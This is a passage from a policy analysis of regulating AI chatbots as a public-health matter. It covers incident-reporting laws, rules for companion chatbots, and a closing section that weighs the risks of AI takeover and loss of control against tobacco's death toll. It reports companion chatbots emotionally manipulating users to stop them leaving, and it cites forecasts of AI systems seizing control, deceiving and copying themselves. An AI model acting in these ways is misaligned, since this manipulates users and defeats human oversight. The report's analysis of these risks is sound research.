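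Companies currently measure different things. OpenAI's figures cover mental distress and emotional attachment, while Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for signs that its chatbot was weakening users' ability to think and act for themselves. Anthropic found severe potential for such harm in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Even careful readers can confuse these categories. Gomez and colleagues, for example, describe OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania as if it included suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI counted separately.

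Ongoing harms are therefore mainly a matter for surveillance. Regularly publishing comparable rates would show governments how common these harms are, and notification would be reserved for sudden or sustained changes. Companies hold the data, so neither publication nor notification is likely to happen everywhere unless the law requires it.

### Reporting laws in Europe and the United States

Existing reporting laws mainly cover events. The EU has one set of rules for AI systems in high-risk uses and another for general-purpose models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, focus on developers of the most advanced models.

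| Rule | What companies report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice adds fixed deadlines |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
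| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models is incomplete because its deadline is vague, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The EU's code of practice for these models sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it, while other companies must show that they comply in some other way. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the deadlines as two days for a disruption affecting critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The five-day rule comes closest to an early warning, since it does not seem to depend on anyone having been hurt.

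New York's deadline is the shortest for ordinary incidents, and its penalties for repeated violations reach $3 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two laws have nearly identical text. New York's law probably has many of the same gaps as California's, and its shorter deadline does not help with incidents it does not cover.

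China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as subjects for monitoring and prevention. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, and advise companies to monitor their systems continuously. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules focus mostly on content and security and less on preventing catastrophes.

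Regulators also differ on what a report should contain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) attributes this to a lack of agreement on what reports are for. The European Commission asks first for a brief account of what went wrong and its likely cause, then for a full explanation in a later report. Under the International Health Regulations, states likewise notify WHO first and send details as they learn them. Reporting in stages suits AI because a company can often see that something is wrong long before it understands why.

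### What an international duty would add

A report to California's authorities need not reach other countries where the same model is in use. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by a China-based organisation with contributors from several countries, assessed how prepared 24 countries were for risks from advanced AI. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and cross-border information sharing was among the clearest gaps. The assessment used only public information, so it would have missed confidential arrangements between governments. It still suggests that a company's warning to one government would often not reach others.

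An international duty would require the government that receives a serious report to pass it on. Countries without their own AI developers would benefit most, since they have no direct access to the companies' records. A central office could also connect incidents that look minor in each country, such as similar patterns of fraud or self-harm after the same model update. The incident channel the United States and China announced in September serves only those two governments.

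The International Health Regulations offer a workable design for reporting AI harms. States must always notify WHO of a short list of events, they apply a test to decide whether to report others, and reports are confidential at first. The design would need one change, because states notify WHO of events in their own territory, and an AI incident may start on a server in California and injure people in Kenya. Both governments should have to report it, since the American authorities could obtain the company's logs and the Kenyan authorities would know about the injuries. The regulations already require something similar, as states must tell WHO about certain risks they discover abroad, such as infected travellers.

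Governments have reasons to hide outbreaks, because other countries may respond by closing their borders and refusing imports. In its Ebola declaration in May, WHO tried to reduce this risk by thanking the Congolese and Ugandan leaders for their frankness and urging other countries not to restrict travel or trade. A government might hide an AI incident for different reasons, such as protecting a national champion, concealing a weakness in its own systems from rivals, or hiding its own role in causing the incident. Gomez and colleagues note that the Russian propaganda campaign came to light through intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors, and that even complete access to AI companies' data would not have revealed it.

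Worries about lawsuits, bad publicity and trade secrets can discourage companies from reporting AI harms. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) compares this with the Biological Weapons Convention, under which concerns about intellectual property have contributed to under-reporting. It contrasts this with European aviation, where the law requires reports of certain safety incidents but protects the people who make them and removes identifying details, so pilots can admit mistakes that others need to learn from. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models borrows part of this idea by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. These protections should not cover companies that conceal incidents, or they would lose nothing by staying silent.

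Incidents that happen entirely inside a company would be the hardest to uncover. A hidden epidemic eventually fills hospitals, and WHO can ask questions when doctors or journalists notice. A stolen model or a failed safety control may leave no trace that outsiders can see, so the company's employees may be the only witnesses. An international office for AI incidents would therefore need to accept reports directly from employees and keep their names confidential, as WHO may do for its unofficial sources when it has good reason.

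## Labels, age limits, bans and harm reduction for AI products

Once officials know that an AI product does harm, they have to decide what to do about the product. The tobacco convention suggests six measures: taxes, warning labels, advertising limits, age limits, disclosure of contents and help with quitting. Its negotiators had one kind of product in mind, but AI products differ widely. A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend, partner or relative. A general assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions on almost anything, and some users also confide in it. A coding agent writes and runs software with little supervision.

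| Measure | Companion chatbot | General assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Possible, if officials can measure the harmful feature | Would make useful answers dearer too | Would tax work for no health reason |
| Warning label | Fits, though its wording matters | Fits emotional and medical conversations | Users already know it is software |
| Advertising limits | Fits, including the chatbot's own pleas to stay | Fits adverts inside conversations | Little to limit |
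| Age limit | Fits best | Fits some features better than the whole product | Little reason for one |
| Disclosure of contents | Tests on distressed or dependent users | The same, plus the quality of its health advice | Security tests, which are not a health matter |
| Help to quit | Fits dependent users | Fits a small minority | Nothing to quit |

These measures are poorly suited to coding agents because the main dangers fall on people other than the user, such as hospital patients when a criminal uses an agent to attack the hospital's network. Lawmakers have mostly left these tools alone. Most American state laws on companion chatbots exempt developer tools and business software, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). China's rules on human-like AI also exclude work assistants, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion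 and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

General assistants are hard to classify in laws on companion chatbots. Most state laws exempt systems whose main purpose is not companionship, but California's definition covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs. IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate* predicts that broad definitions like this will run into problems as similar technology spreads across the economy.

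### Tax, labels and advertising

No government appears to tax chatbots to protect health. Many chatbots are free, so a tax set as a share of the retail price, as with cigarettes, would raise nothing from them. A government could instead charge companies for each hour users spend talking to a chatbot, but the charge would be the same whether the chatbot was teaching algebra or flattering the user. Britain's levy on soft drinks is a better model. Since 2018 it has charged more for drinks with more sugar, and manufacturers cut the sugar in many drinks to avoid it. An AI version would need an agreed measure of the harmful feature, which regulators lack.

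New York comes nearest with its 2025 law on companion chatbots. Companies that break it can face fines of up to $15,000 a day, which help fund suicide prevention, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. A company that complies pays nothing, however dependent its users become.

Labels are much more common. MultiState counted twelve US states that had enacted companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, all of which require reminders that the user is talking to AI. New York and four other states require one every three hours for everyone, while Connecticut and Washington require one every hour for minors. In China, companies must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and show a pop-up to anyone who seems dependent.

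Unlike cigarette warnings, which describe a disease, reminders that a chatbot is artificial only describe the product, and many users already know what it is. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) found in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* that teenagers who knew their companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue in University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that reminders could sadden people who rely on a chatbot for support and, in extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts.

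*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), by contrast, links intense use for companionship to lower well-being and recommends telling users explicitly that a chatbot has no feelings and cannot replace human care. Neither side has tested reminders on users. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study how reminders affect dependence and which wording works best, according to Michigan State University (2026). Until reminders are tested, legislators have no evidence for choosing between intervals of one, two or three hours. California's 2025 law also requires a notice that is closer to a health warning. Companies must disclose that companion chatbots may not suit minors, the ABA Journal reports.

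Limits on advertising could cover adverts for chatbots or adverts inside them. California's law on children and companion chatbots, which the governor signed in September 2026, covers adverts inside them. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies may not target a child with adverts based on personal information from the conversation, but they may show labelled adverts related to what the child wants to buy during that session. Chatbots also may not ask a child for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

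Unlike a cigarette, a companion chatbot can also promote itself in conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Some received a neutral reply and others a manipulative one, such as a plea that the chatbot existed only for them. The manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mostly because of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. California's law requires companies to prevent their chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks, and China's rules forbid companies from obstructing any user who wants to leave. These rules are probably the best use of the advertising precedent because they address a tactic that researchers have seen work.

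### Age limits and school bans

New York has gone furthest among the American states. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that from 1 January 2027 the state will prohibit a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18. Chatbots may not claim to have emotions or a real relationship with the child, use flattery or encourage secrecy. The state can sue for damages and seek to shut a chatbot down. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection organisation, told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined, so companies may not know when ordinary responsiveness becomes an offence.

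California's law also limits children's use of companion chatbots to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day by default, with notifications and memory of earlier conversations turned off. Only a parent can change these settings. If a company decides that a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent or connect the child to a crisis line. Most of these duties begin in July 2027.

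Since 15 July 2026, China has barred companies from offering virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18 and has required a parent's consent for children under 14 to use other companion services. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI and not to real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). This is a reason for concern, though the survey cannot show whether chatbots caused the preference.

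The first results in China resemble what happens when a government restricts one of several similar products and users switch to the others. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba discontinued companion features in their general assistants on the day the rules took effect. Other companion apps then reported an influx of users. Some of those apps began checking identity documents, so children may have moved to better-guarded services, but nobody has published figures on how many passed the checks or went elsewhere.

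Checking age online is also more intrusive than checking it in a shop, where a cashier looks at a customer's identity card and hands it back. New York requires companies to offer several ways to prove age, including one that needs no government document, and to delete the age data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). California lets companies rely on age information from the phone or app store. A company that does not determine ages must give everyone the protections meant for children, so an adult may face the one-hour limit until the company determines their age.

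School bans resemble smoke-free places more than age limits because they apply to a location. In September 2026 New York City barred pupils up to eighth grade (about age 13 or 14) from using AI in class. The ban covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the city's enrolment (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). Los Angeles suspended generative AI on school devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students for a year.

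*America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that New York City and Los Angeles had already blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 but softened their position within months. This time, organised groups of parents and teachers want the moratoriums to last. One of these groups complains that New York City has no metrics for evaluating AI tools. If so, it would also be hard to judge whether the ban helps. Smoke-free laws protect everyone in the room from other people's smoke, whereas a school ban mainly protects the pupils' own learning, and pupils can still open a chatbot at home. A school ban is therefore weak evidence for a health treaty, whatever its merits as education policy.

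### Disclosure of contents and help to quit

Under the tobacco convention, manufacturers must tell governments what their products contain and emit. The equivalent for a chatbot is its behaviour under test, more than its code, for example how it responds to a user who hints at suicide. California will require companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and to submit to independent audits. The audit reports stay confidential, but the attorney general will publish a yearly summary from 2028. In China, companies must send a safety assessment to the authorities before launching a companion service and again when it reaches a million registered or 100,000 monthly users.

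Cigarette testing also shows how such tests can mislead. For decades, laboratories measured tar with machines that smoked every cigarette in the same way, and companies sold brands with low readings as "light". Smokers inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes, so they took in far more tar than the machines measured. A chatbot could similarly pass a standard test and behave differently after weeks of conversation with a lonely teenager. Auditors would need to test long conversations and repeat the tests after each major update.

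The cost of this work also affects who supports it. OpenAI endorsed the California law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). Trade associations told the California Assembly that the law's duties were too prescriptive, and one group argued that they would burden startups disproportionately. Smaller cigarette companies made a similar complaint about the 2009 law that Philip Morris supported. OpenAI's endorsement does not make the audits less useful, but legislators could reduce the burden on smaller companies by scaling the audits to a company's size.

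Help with quitting has been the most neglected measure for AI. Smokers can use medicines and counselling tested in trials, but no comparable treatment exists for dependence on a chatbot. Abrupt changes to a chatbot can also hurt its users. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises Reddit posts, including one by a person who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year. After an update made the companion colder, the user grieved as if for a person and gave it up altogether, without a planned withdrawal.

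China's rules partly address this by requiring advance notice when a service closes. ByteDance gave users of its discontinued feature three months to move their data, but steered them to another of its own companion apps, which encouraged them to switch products rather than quit. A better rule might let users gradually reduce a companion's warmth, with human help available as they do so.

### Harm reduction and demand reduction

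Demand reduction aims to make people use a product less or not at all. Harm reduction makes an activity safer for those who continue it. The classic example is giving clean needles to people who inject drugs, which prevents HIV infections without requiring them to stop. California's law combines the two, with time limits that reduce use and rules against flattery that make the remaining use safer.

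Harm reduction needs evidence about which design changes help. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with its users. Attachment peaked when the model was moderately relationship-seeking, so a company that toned down an extremely relationship-seeking chatbot could make its users more attached. According to the paper, growing attachment is not necessarily bad, since healthy human relationships deepen too. A regulator would therefore have to measure loneliness and daily functioning as well as attachment.

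Wagner and colleagues apply harm reduction to the form of regulation rather than to AI products. They start from the principle that a practical measure that reduces harm may be better than an ideal one governments cannot deliver. Their ideal would be laws with clear definitions and penalties. But technology changes faster than legislation, so a narrow definition of AI soon goes out of date, while a broad one leaves companies unsure what it covers. They recommend starting with voluntary standards, or "soft law", which can change more quickly.

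Wagner and colleagues accept that voluntary standards are hard to enforce, and propose tying them to law. For instance, a regulator could be more lenient with companies that meet a standard. American regulators already use the standards of the Joint Commission, a private accreditation body, to oversee hospitals. Wagner and colleagues also warn that governments might accidentally ban AI tools that are useful for health.

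New York's ban on flattery seems to justify their concern about definitions. Their claim that legislation is too slow looks weaker, since California passed its first companion chatbot law in October 2025 and replaced part of it within a year. Accreditation also influences American hospitals because it helps them qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme. A chatbot company has no such incentive unless a legislature creates one. Soft law would be most useful for setting the details of tests, which change often, while statutes make the tests compulsory.

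### How e-cigarettes divided the tobacco convention's members

E-cigarettes heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine but no tobacco leaf, and they are far less dangerous than cigarettes because nothing burns. The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control defines tobacco products as products made wholly or partly of leaf tobacco, so most e-cigarettes fall outside the definition. The parties confirmed in 2018 that it covers products that heat real tobacco.

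Both sides of the dispute over e-cigarettes can cite the convention. Supporters quote its definition of tobacco control, which includes "harm reduction strategies". But those strategies must work by "eliminating or reducing" people's consumption of tobacco products and exposure to smoke, and the convention's stated objective is to reduce tobacco use "continually and substantially". A smoker who switches completely to e-cigarettes meets both conditions but is probably still addicted to nicotine, and the convention also obliges parties to prevent and reduce nicotine addiction.

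A trial in England supports choosing e-cigarettes if the goal is to reduce lung cancer, but nicotine patches or gum if the goal is to end addiction. In results published in 2019, Peter Hajek and colleagues randomly assigned 886 people at stop-smoking clinics to e-cigarettes or to products such as nicotine patches and gum. After a year, 18% of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of the other group. But 63 of the 79 people who had quit with e-cigarettes were still using them, compared with four of the 44 who had quit with the other products. That left only 16 people in the e-cigarette group who had given up both cigarettes and the substitute, compared with 40 in the other group.

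Young people complicate the choice further. In 2019, 27.5% of American high school students said they had used an e-cigarette in the past month, and many of them might never have smoked. Cigarette companies also sell e-cigarettes, so officials who follow Article 5.3 distrust the argument for harm reduction even where trials support it.

The parties have not resolved the dispute. In 2014 they invited one another to consider prohibiting or regulating e-cigarettes, and governments have done both. Britain's Royal College of Physicians, which had warned the public about smoking in 1962, recommended in 2016 encouraging smokers to switch to e-cigarettes, while India banned their sale in 2019. By late 2023, WHO counted 34 countries that had banned them.

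An AI treaty could run into the same two problems. Its definition might cover companion apps but miss the general assistants that people use instead, as the tobacco definition covers cigarettes but misses most e-cigarettes. Its goal might also be unclear. If a company made its companion less flattering and more likely to suggest human help, cautious people who had avoided it might sign up. Total use would then rise while the harm to each user fell, so the treaty's members would have to decide in advance whether they aimed to reduce total use or harm per user.

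### A treaty for products that also do good

Cigarettes used exactly as their makers intend kill up to half of the people who keep smoking them. Nobody can make that claim about chatbots, since trials so far suggest modest benefits for people with depression or anxiety. Assistants and coding agents also save people time and help them learn. Under a treaty that aimed to reduce AI use "continually and substantially", losing these benefits would count as success.

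Chinese officials evidently want people to use some AI companion products more and others less. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full rules, includes an article encouraging companies to expand human-like AI in care for children and companionship for the elderly. Other articles forbid companies to cultivate dependence or to make replacing human contact a goal of the service.

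An AI treaty could follow that pattern by aiming to reduce named harms from most products, and to reduce use only of the very few AI products with little legitimate purpose. The closest equivalent to a cigarette is probably an app that turns photographs of real women into fake nudes, because its intended use causes the harm. A companion chatbot that poses as a child's girlfriend is a weaker but still reasonable example.

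Supporters of a health framing can reply that a health approach need not be hostile to its product, since governments already regulate alcohol, medicines and cars for health reasons although people value all three. Alcohol laws combine taxes and age limits with rules on particular behaviour, such as driving after drinking. Medicines have to pass trials before sale, and the most dangerous ones need a prescription.

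Cars show the benefits and limits of such an approach. In the United States, road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 to about 1.3 in 2023, as roads, vehicles and drivers improved. But Americans drove nearly 60 times as many miles, so total deaths roughly tripled, in line with population growth. AI use is growing much faster than driving ever did, so the total harm from chatbots could also rise even as they become safer.

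Comparing AI products with alcohol and cars supports regulation more than it supports a tobacco-style treaty. WHO members have only a non-binding strategy on alcohol. Countries cooperate on car safety mainly through agreements on technical standards, including a 1958 United Nations agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals of vehicles and parts. Similar agreements on chatbot tests could let a small country rely on an audit done in another country.

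Overly strict controls can block beneficial uses, as they have with medicines. The drug conventions call the medical use of narcotics "indispensable", but hospitals in many poor countries lack morphine, partly because of burdensome rules and fear of diversion to illegal use. An AI treaty that treated every emotional conversation as a danger could similarly cut off support for people who have no therapist.

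### Paternalism and free speech

Critics may object that adults should be free to choose artificial company. Supporters of tobacco control answer similar objections by pointing out that most smokers become addicted when young and that their smoke harms other people. The first point partly applies to chatbots, which is why age limits have wide support. The second hardly applies, because one person's use of a chatbot does not make the people nearby ill.

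*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin Yanyan, 2026) compares Chinese and American rules on artificial intimacy and finds that the two countries start from different views of the user. American law leaves people to decide how close they want to be to a chatbot and intervenes only in extremes such as suicide. Chinese officials regard users as vulnerable and try to protect their ties to other people. The 2026 laws in New York and California have narrowed this difference for children by regulating flattery and simulated romance, but it remains largely unchanged for adults.

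The strongest paternalist case for protecting adults concerns product design, because a person who wants to stop talking to a chatbot and gets a carefully worded plea to stay is not exercising much freedom. Rules against such pleas restrict companies more than users. A compulsory daily limit for adults would be harder to defend while nobody knows whether their use harms them. This objection would not apply to limits that users set for themselves.

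Free speech protection is a more serious obstacle, at least in the United States. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, ruling that the games were protected speech. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words are protected too. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to give that protection to the output of Character.AI's chatbot.

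Restrictions can also cut young people off from things they need. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised this objection to California's separate law on addictive social media, which it expected to act as a full ban for under-16s. The chatbot law is meant to avoid this problem by letting chatbots give children suitable information about abuse, neglect and bullying. It also excuses companies from alerting a parent when doing so could put the child at serious risk.

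The measures differ in how much they burden speech. A rule that forbids chatbots from expressing certain opinions or feelings regulates content directly, while a time limit or an easy exit does not depend on what the chatbot says. A compulsory warning falls between the two. American judges blocked one set of picture warnings for cigarettes in 2012, and an appeals court upheld a later set in 2024. The tobacco convention lets states whose constitutions rule out an advertising ban restrict advertising instead. A chatbot treaty would need a similar clause to include the United States, but it could make the rules on exits, testing and children's time limits binding on all parties.

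## Catastrophic and loss-of-control risks under a health framing

Rules on exits, testing and time limits deal with products people already use. They would do nothing about an AI system that its developer could no longer control, and very little about someone who used an assistant to design a pathogen. A critic can therefore object that a health framing would lead international agreements on AI to cover the milder harms and leave out the worst.

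### The neglect argument

The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Health policy ranks threats by the harm that researchers have observed.
2. Nobody has observed any death or illness from a loss of control over AI.
3. Health policy therefore ranks loss of control near the bottom.

An AI treaty that took its priorities from health institutions would copy this ranking. Burden-of-disease estimates would lead to the same ranking because they count only past deaths and illness.

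Published work on AI and public health mostly gives little attention to catastrophic risks. Wagner and colleagues set existential threats aside in a single clause. The three recommendations from the WHO-supported workshop in January 2026 all concern mental health, but this is weak evidence of neglect because the organisers convened the workshop to discuss that subject. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, Armitage (2025), a researcher at the University of Nottingham's medical school, writes that the medical literature contains very little about the threat from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most fields. He did not count papers, so this is an informed impression.

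### Preparing for events that have not happened

The first premise fits tobacco control well but pandemic preparedness poorly. The International Health Regulations require states to report even a single case of smallpox, and governments still store vaccine against it, although it has infected nobody since 1978. In 2018 WHO added "Disease X" to its research priorities, as a name for an unknown pathogen that might cause a future epidemic.

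In 1983 WHO's members, meeting as the World Health Assembly, endorsed an expert committee's conclusion that nuclear weapons were the greatest immediate threat to human health and welfare. Smoking was already killing millions of people a year, and nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for 38 years, so the conclusion could not have been based on observed deaths alone.

The first premise is therefore false as a general statement. Health institutions act on harms that have not occurred, but usually when scientists can explain how the harm would happen and can point to a related disaster. Officials preparing for Disease X can point to the 1918 influenza, which killed 1% to 5% of the world's population, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025). The 1983 Assembly could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers can explain how a loss of control over AI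 might happen, but they have no related disaster to point to.

Scientists have occasionally asked for action before any harm has occurred. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. Nobody has made one, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the biologists thought such bacteria would probably bypass the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The case for stopping work on AI that might escape control is similar, except that the biologists could reason from well-understood facts about immunity. AI researchers cannot yet predict as confidently how a more capable system will behave.

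Governments also tend to lose interest in rare events as memory of the last one fades. WHO's members began negotiating the pandemic treaty during COVID-19, and five years later they still have not finished its annex. A health framing can cover loss-of-control risks, but it does not ensure that governments would stay attentive to them.

### The yearly risk that would equal tobacco's toll

A simple calculation puts a possible extinction on the same scale as an observed burden. WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026) gives tobacco's toll as more than 7 million deaths a year, and the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion. If the probability of human extinction in a given year is p, the expected number of deaths that year is p × 8.2 billion. Expected deaths equal tobacco's toll when

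p = 7 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.085%,

which is about one chance in 1,170. The figure of 8 million deaths, which WHO used for years, gives 0.098%. One in a thousand is therefore a good round number.

Counting lost years of life instead of deaths lowers the threshold, because smoking mostly kills older people. If a person who dies from smoking loses 25 years of life and the average person alive today has 40 years left, the threshold falls to about 0.05%.

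Most published estimates cover a century, so they must be converted to yearly ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament in which the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting ordinary events, gave 0.38%. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten. His category also includes a permanent collapse that some people survive, so the table overstates the deaths his estimate implies. For comparison, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, which researchers derived from how long the genus *Homo* has survived.

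| Estimate | As stated | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | Below 1 in 870,000 a year | Below 0.00012% | Below 9,400 |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | 0.4 million |
| AI, specialists in the same tournament | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 3.3 million |
| Equal to tobacco | | 0.085% | 7 million |
| AI, Ord | 1 in 10 within a century | 0.105% | 8.6 million |

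Estimates of extinction risk from AI fall on both sides of the tobacco threshold. Even the superforecasters' figure implies an expected toll not far below malaria's, which is about 600,000 deaths a year. Someone who ranks extinction from AI well below the major diseases has to believe that its yearly risk is a small fraction of one in a thousand.

### Objections to the calculation

The result depends entirely on p, which nobody has measured. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about extinction, who concedes that forecasters lack the actuarial statistics for it that they have for asteroid strikes. In a survey of 2,778 AI authors that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on how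 the researchers worded the question.

Such numbers can also gain false precision as people repeat them. Ord judged the total risk of existential catastrophe this century, from all causes, to be about one in six. *Artificial intelligence challenges in the face of biological threats*, a health paper, gives this as 16.67%. A health ministry that quoted the percentage would be presenting one philosopher's judgement as a measurement.

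Anyone able to check the historical rate of human extinction will find that it is zero, however dangerous the past was, because no one would be left to check after an extinction. The record is also of little use for judging a technology that did not exist for most of it. Some sceptics nonetheless argue that forecasts should start from this rate.

A deeper worry is that multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number lets any imaginable disaster outrank any real one. The problem is worst for people who also count future generations. Jecker and colleagues reject counting them, partly because, they argue, people who never come to exist have not been wronged. The calculation here counts only people now alive, so it does not depend on whether they are right.

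An estimate of the deaths AI might cause leaves out the lives it might save. Jecker and colleagues complain that writers on existential risk seldom weigh AI's benefits, and mention two new antibiotics that researchers found with its help. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 6 million more deaths, nearly as many as tobacco causes each year. This estimate is as speculative as the estimates of extinction.

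A government also cannot choose a policy from expected deaths alone, because it needs to know how much the policy would reduce them. Officials have good estimates from trials and natural experiments of how much higher taxes reduce smoking. If the yearly risk of extinction were 0.1% and a treaty cut it by a tenth, the treaty would save an expected 820,000 lives a year. But there is no evidence of how much any treaty would cut the risk, so a health economist comparing one with a tobacco tax would have to guess the treaty's effect.

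### The debate in late 2026

In November 2026 the researcher Paul Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning that AI systems may well take over within three years. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that September. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), by a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that the American president could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after such a takeover.

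Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A takeover need not kill everyone, so this figure does not belong in the table. At a 10% yearly risk, expected deaths would equal tobacco's toll if a takeover killed 70 million people on average, or 0.85% of humanity. If Christiano's estimate were ten times too high and the risk were 1%, a takeover would have to kill about 700 million on average to match tobacco's toll.

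In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, developers will within a year have a system capable of overthrowing the government. He thought no single current method had better than even odds of keeping such a system under human control. According to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton agreed that superintelligence is closer than people had expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

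In October, METR's reviewers were less worried about Anthropic's July models, which they thought were probably not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The two judgements are compatible because METR assessed existing models, while Christiano was forecasting future ones.

The largest recent survey of expert opinion covers 24 kinds of AI risk, including loss of control. In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts over several rounds, in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. They gave the highest figure, 21.5%, to dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception, weapons design and AI systems that spread copies of themselves.

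These figures are less alarming than they look. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a $100 billion financial loss with no deaths. A 21.5% chance over five years of an event that killed exactly a million people comes to 43,000 expected deaths a year, far below tobacco's toll. The experts also gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance, which suggests many experts considered the threshold easy to reach. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of belief and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

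Many researchers remain sceptical about extinction or takeover. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reproduces comments from a survey of AI experts. One respondent thought the more pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another distrusted forecasts that extrapolate from growth in computing power to human-level intelligence. A third wrote that intelligence and autonomy are "orthogonal", meaning a system can become more intelligent without becoming more inclined to act on its own. This is true in principle, but developers now build autonomy into their products because customers will pay for agents that finish long tasks without supervision.

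Another respondent thought people wrongly expect catastrophe to come from rogue AI when it could come from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". If so, the catastrophe would be an ongoing condition, and routine surveillance like that of health agencies would be a good way to notice it. The takeover Christiano describes would leave far less time to collect statistics.

### Where AI systems differ from cigarettes and germs

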